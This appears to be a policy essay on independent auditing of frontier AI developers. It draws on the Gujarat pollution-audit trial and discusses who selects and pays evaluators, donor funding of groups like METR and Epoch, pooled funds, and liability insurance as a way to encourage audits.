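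Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would have a year to hire an IVO after the department first licensed one with room for a client. If the department never licensed such an IVO, the duty would never begin. But a single IVO with room for one client would start the one-year period for every very large developer, and the others could comply only if the department licensed more IVOs in time. Congress's auditors would report each year on how many licensed IVOs there were and whether they could meet demand.

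## Who chooses and pays the auditor: a trial in Gujarat and the case for insurers

Even the FRONTIER Act would let each developer choose and pay its own auditor, although the largest would have to pick a licensed IVO. This may help explain why developers have become more willing to accept audits, since an auditor that hopes to be hired again is less of a threat. The best evidence on how much this arrangement matters comes from textile mills in western India, where researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors.

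### How Gujarat's auditors reported pollution

In 1995 farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat sued over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, and the state's High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to undergo outside audits. This history comes from *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programs and supported the later audit experiment.

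The auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its pollution and reported to the state pollution board. Several rules were meant to prevent cheating. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report, but the plants still chose and paid them.

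Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about $480 on average for an audit. Doing the work properly at a textile plant would have cost roughly $800, which suggests that many auditors were probably skipping measurements and making up results. Gujarat's pollution control board thought the reports were unreliable and gave them only a cursory review. Industry then went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board did not act on them.

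The researchers and the board tested a new system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, and a lottery put 233 of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid every auditor about $900 per plant, whatever the auditor reported.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within two weeks.
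- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per plant and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old rules. At these plants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that the plant was within the legal limit. The new rules reduced such false reports by about 80 percent. The table shows how many readings of soot and other particles fell just below the limit, where a made-up figure attracts little attention.

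| Rules | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Colleges' readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Auditors under the new rules still reported too many such readings, but far fewer than before. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they also reported more pollution at the plants that had not chosen them. The improvement therefore came mostly from the incentives, not from better auditors joining the trial.

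The plants responded by cutting pollution by 28 percent, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The four economists belong to J-PAL, a research network. The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it by a third to a half. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

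Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the board punished violations. A plant that exceeded the limit by less than half rarely risked being closed or losing its electricity, but one at more than ten times the limit usually did. Accurate reports changed plants' behavior where the board was likely to act on those reports.

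The trial tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. For example, without re-checks, a plant could still bribe the auditor it had been assigned. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own.

Gujarat adopted only part of the package. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors at random and plants have paid a fixed fee. But as of 2019, according to 3ie, officials were still reviewing the reports themselves and had not introduced on-site re-checks. Officials gave no reason, though 3ie suggests a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may have prevented fuller adoption. The trial therefore cannot show whether the weaker statewide version works.

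### What carries over to AI

The colleges could measure the same chimney again a few days later, using the same method, and compare the result with the same legal limit. Only some claims about AI can be rechecked this way.

| Claim | Whether a second evaluator could re-check it |
|---|---|
| The model refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests | Yes, with new requests, if the developer keeps the same version available |
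| The test environment had no internet connection last March | Only from logs, if they are complete and nobody altered them |
| AI has doubled the pace of the company's research | Only by judging much the same records again |
| The risk of a catastrophe is low | No, because a year without a catastrophe is likely either way |

New testing methods could make the first kind of claim easier to re-check. In August 2026, researchers led by Andrew Trask of the nonprofit OpenMined described a pilot in which the evaluator AVERI tested Google's Gemini without showing Google the test questions. An evaluator that tests a model through its developer's service normally has to reveal its questions, and the developer could then train the model to pass. Questions that stay hidden could be used again. MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see* (2026) points out that the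 evaluators still had to trust Google in part.

Penalties must be larger when re-checks catch fewer lies. If one report in five is re-checked and the re-check always exposes a lie, an auditor does not gain by lying on average if being caught would lose it more than five times what the lie gains. If the re-check exposes only one lie in four, the loss must be more than 20 times the gain. An accuracy bonus is even harder to apply to AI, because nobody has a correct answer to compare the report with for the last two claims in the table.

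Gujarat also had more auditors to choose from than AI does. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked in the trial's two regions, and each visit took about a day. An AI evaluator may need months to understand a developer's systems, and few organizations can do the work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's business. In AI, longer assignments would also mean that fewer evaluators learn each developer's secrets.

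A developer that dislikes its assigned evaluator can usually decline, whereas the plants had no legal right to refuse an audit. Even so, about 30 percent of the plants submitted no report in a typical year, under either set of rules. Some had closed or said the rules did not apply to them, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants were avoiding audits. Random assignment made the reports more honest but did not get more plants to submit them. For developers, random assignment would probably have to come with a duty to be audited.

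### Where AI evaluators get their money

Most of Gujarat's auditors depended on fees from the plants. The best-known AI evaluators rely mainly on donors, which frees them from that conflict of interest but creates others.

METR received about $17 million of the $38 million that the Audacious Project, a group of donors, raised for work on dangerous AI capabilities, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In 2026, METR raised about $71 million in commitments, and its *Updates* lists risk assessments and incident investigations among the uses. METR's supporters include foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a small amount from advising the European AI Office. It does not accept donations from employees of frontier developers.

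Epoch AI, a nonprofit that runs benchmarks and tracks the industry, is more dependent on one donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists grants from the foundation Coefficient Giving of $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the foundation's main funders, was an early investor in Anthropic. Such a donor has less direct influence than a client, but an evaluator that relies on its money still has a reason to avoid displeasing it.

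Epoch has also taken money from a developer. OpenAI paid for most of the original problems in FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark, and had access to many of them. Epoch disclosed this only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark. It later said its contract had prevented it from telling people sooner, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to. People could not judge the risk of bias without knowing who had paid, though the funding did not prove that the score was wrong.

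Donors cannot replace everything that developers provide. With enough donations, METR could buy the tokens it now gets free, but only the developer can give it access to an unreleased model.

Donations may also be too small to pay the specialists that evaluators need. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, posting as elizabethbarnes, explained that METR competes with frontier developers on pay because it has to hire people who might otherwise work for them. A law requiring regular audits of every frontier developer would make this shortage of money worse unless it also provided funding.

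### Pooled funds and assignment by government

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposed that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies spending $19 billion to $100 billion, that would be about $10 million to $50 million, similar to what a large American company pays its financial auditor.

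An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would rotate evaluators that work with a single company and give them a protected way to report interference. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, could provide the initial funding.

The fund would copy Gujarat's central payment and could copy its random assignment, but it would not by itself provide re-checks. Its formula may also charge the wrong companies, because developers that rent computing power from cloud companies have less capital spending than those that build their own data centers. More seriously, contributions would be voluntary, so contributors could stop paying if the fund chose an evaluator that embarrassed them.

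A government could prevent this by collecting the money as a fee and assigning the evaluators itself. The proposals in Congress don't go this far. The draft bill of June 2026 would have given CAISI $100 million a year and had it license IVOs, but each developer would have hired its own, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Licensing sets a minimum standard, but a developer can still look for the most lenient licensed auditor.

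Assignment would also give developers a stronger reason to resist. A company that already worries about leaks might have to admit an evaluator it distrusts, perhaps one that recently worked with its closest rival. As a compromise, the government could name three qualified evaluators, let the developer reject one, and choose at random between the other two. The developer could then avoid a particular evaluator but couldn't select the most lenient. Parties to an arbitration often choose an arbitrator in a similar way.

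### The argument for insurers

Another approach is to choose an auditor who loses money when the check is wrong. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of a German brewery where a boiler exploded in 1865, killing one person. Afterward, more than 20 business owners formed an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it became the first of the TÜV inspection companies.

Fire insurers similarly backed the creation of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products. UL began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, because insurers needed to know which electrical equipment was likely to burn down the buildings they insured.

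Manufacturers now pay UL, which seems to create the same conflict of interest as in Gujarat. In AI Frontiers, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that the system still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn, so they want a serious test. But an AI agent may harm a company that never bought it, so its developer's customers have little reason to demand a serious test.

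Weil therefore wants the law to make frontier developers carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risk would lose money on claims, and one that overestimated it would lose the client. Insurers could hire evaluators, raise the premium of a developer whose systems were hard to assess, and make coverage depend on fixing problems. A new training run or the public release of model weights could trigger a new assessment. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims, but would not need to judge the models.

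He gives two answers to the objection that nobody has enough data to price such risks. Insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a history of losses, and they can charge more when they are uncertain. He also expects the precautions that prevent ordinary claims, such as better containment and monitoring, to reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

Weil concedes that premiums would not reflect the most extreme risks. An insurer with $10 billion can lose at most 1 percent of the cost of a $1 trillion disaster, so it has little reason to care about the rest. For these risks he suggests other measures, including public oversight, government backing, and a rule that makes every frontier developer pay part of the cost of a disaster caused by any of them, as American nuclear operators already do.

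Insurance also covers only some legal risks. California law bars insurers from paying civil penalties that the state's attorney general wins under the Unfair Competition Law, so an insurer would have no stake in that part of the state's case against OpenAI. A well-insured developer would therefore still have legal reasons to limit what evaluators write down.

### When insurance makes companies more careful

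Insurance can also make a company less careful because someone else will pay for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Insurers have enforced safety codes and funded research, but some have underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged policyholders to hide information. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from a larger market for AI insurance, though he says the company did not fund the paper.

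Insurance can help only if companies would otherwise take too little care, and only if it gives the insurer both the means and the motive to change what those companies do. The table applies Trout's main conditions to frontier AI.

| Condition | Whether frontier AI meets it |
|---|---|
| Companies take too little care without insurance | Probably. Trout cites the race for market share, overconfident founders, and safety research that also benefits rivals |
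| Customers do not already demand enough care | Yes for harm to outsiders, less so for faulty products |
| The insurer can monitor the company and make it change | Not yet. Few insurers have the expertise, and developers restrict access |
| A specialized insurer covers the major developers | No |
| The company cannot simply insure itself through its own subsidiary | No. Developers remain free to do this |

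Trout concludes that the market will not meet these conditions by itself. He recommends a law that would lead the major developers to use one specialized insurer for catastrophic risks, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders). He would not let a developer satisfy the law with an insurer it alone owns, because only the developer's money would still be at risk.

Trout and Weil disagree about which risks to insure. Weil would start with reasonably likely harms, which competing insurers can price. Trout would focus on rare disasters, because customers and ordinary lawsuits already give companies some reason to prevent smaller accidents. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't fit either plan well. It harmed an outsider, but OpenAI could probably afford the damages without an insurer.

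A mutual would also give developers a financial reason to want one another inspected strictly. If OpenAI caused a large loss, Anthropic and Google would help pay for it through the mutual. But OpenAI would object if the inspectors passed its secrets to the other members, so the mutual would need independent staff and strict limits on what members could see.

### What insurers cover and exclude

Some insurers already cover some AI risks. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. AI Frontiers reports that underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies that cover losses from chatbots' mistakes, and that some cyber insurance covers security failures caused by AI.

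Other insurers have been withdrawing. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. W. R. Berkley had drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them. Insurers worry especially that a fault in one widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once.

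Excluding AI from general insurance policies could increase demand for outside checks. A hospital or bank that loses this coverage has more reason to ask the developer for proof, or to buy specialist insurance that requires such proof. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers insurance for AI agents, along with a safety standard and audits against that standard. Armilla, a Canadian company, tests a model before arranging coverage against a decline in the model's performance.

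These companies mostly check things an evaluator can measure again, such as how often a model makes mistakes, whether it leaks data and how well it resists attacks. Their usual customers are businesses that sell or use AI tools. A frontier developer that wants to insure against a catastrophe needs a policy backed by far more money, as well as much harder checks.

Insurers sometimes check a customer's claims only after a loss. In 2022, after a ransomware attack on International Control Services, Travelers asked a US court to cancel the company's cyber policy. Travelers said the company had wrongly claimed to require a second proof of identity at login. International Control Services agreed to give up the policy. The threat of cancellation discourages false statements on an application, but it does not reveal the weakness before an attack.

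Frontier developers have had trouble buying enough coverage. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of coverage for emerging AI risks, although another source said it was much less. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims. Anthropic had just agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit, five times the higher estimate of OpenAI's coverage.

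### When a discount pays for an audit

An insurer could encourage audits by offering audited developers a discount. In an invented example, an audit costs a developer $3 million a year in fees and staff time.

| Annual premium | Discount for an audit | Saving | Gain or loss after paying for the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10% | $1 million | −$2 million |
| $10 million | 40% | $4 million | $1 million |
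| $50 million | 10% | $5 million | $2 million |

The discount covers the cost of the audit only if it saves the developer more than the audit costs. For a $3 million audit, the discount must exceed 30 percent on a $10 million premium, or 6 percent on a $50 million one. If the developer also expects the audit to add $2 million to its legal costs by giving opponents evidence, the discount on the $10 million premium must exceed 50 percent. Discounts on the small policies that insurers can price most easily are therefore the least likely to cover the cost of a serious audit.

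An insurer can afford a discount only if the audit reduces claims or shows that the developer was safer than the insurer thought. Suppose half of all developers are careful, with expected claims of $4 million a year each, and the rest are risky, with expected claims of $12 million each. An insurer that cannot tell them apart charges each developer $8 million, leaving aside its own costs and profit. A careful developer can pay $3 million for an audit and $4 million for insurance, saving $1 million. Once the careful developers have been audited, the insurer knows that the others are risky and charges them $12 million each.

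If an audit costs $5 million, a careful developer would pay $9 million for the audit and insurance together, and has no reason to be the first to get audited. An insurer could change this by charging every unaudited developer $12 million from the start, but a competitor could then offer insurance without an audit for $8 million and take its customers. This is an argument for Trout's single insurer, which could insist on audits without losing business but could also overcharge. A mutual would have less reason to overcharge because its policyholders own it, but the developers would then partly control the organization that chooses their auditors.
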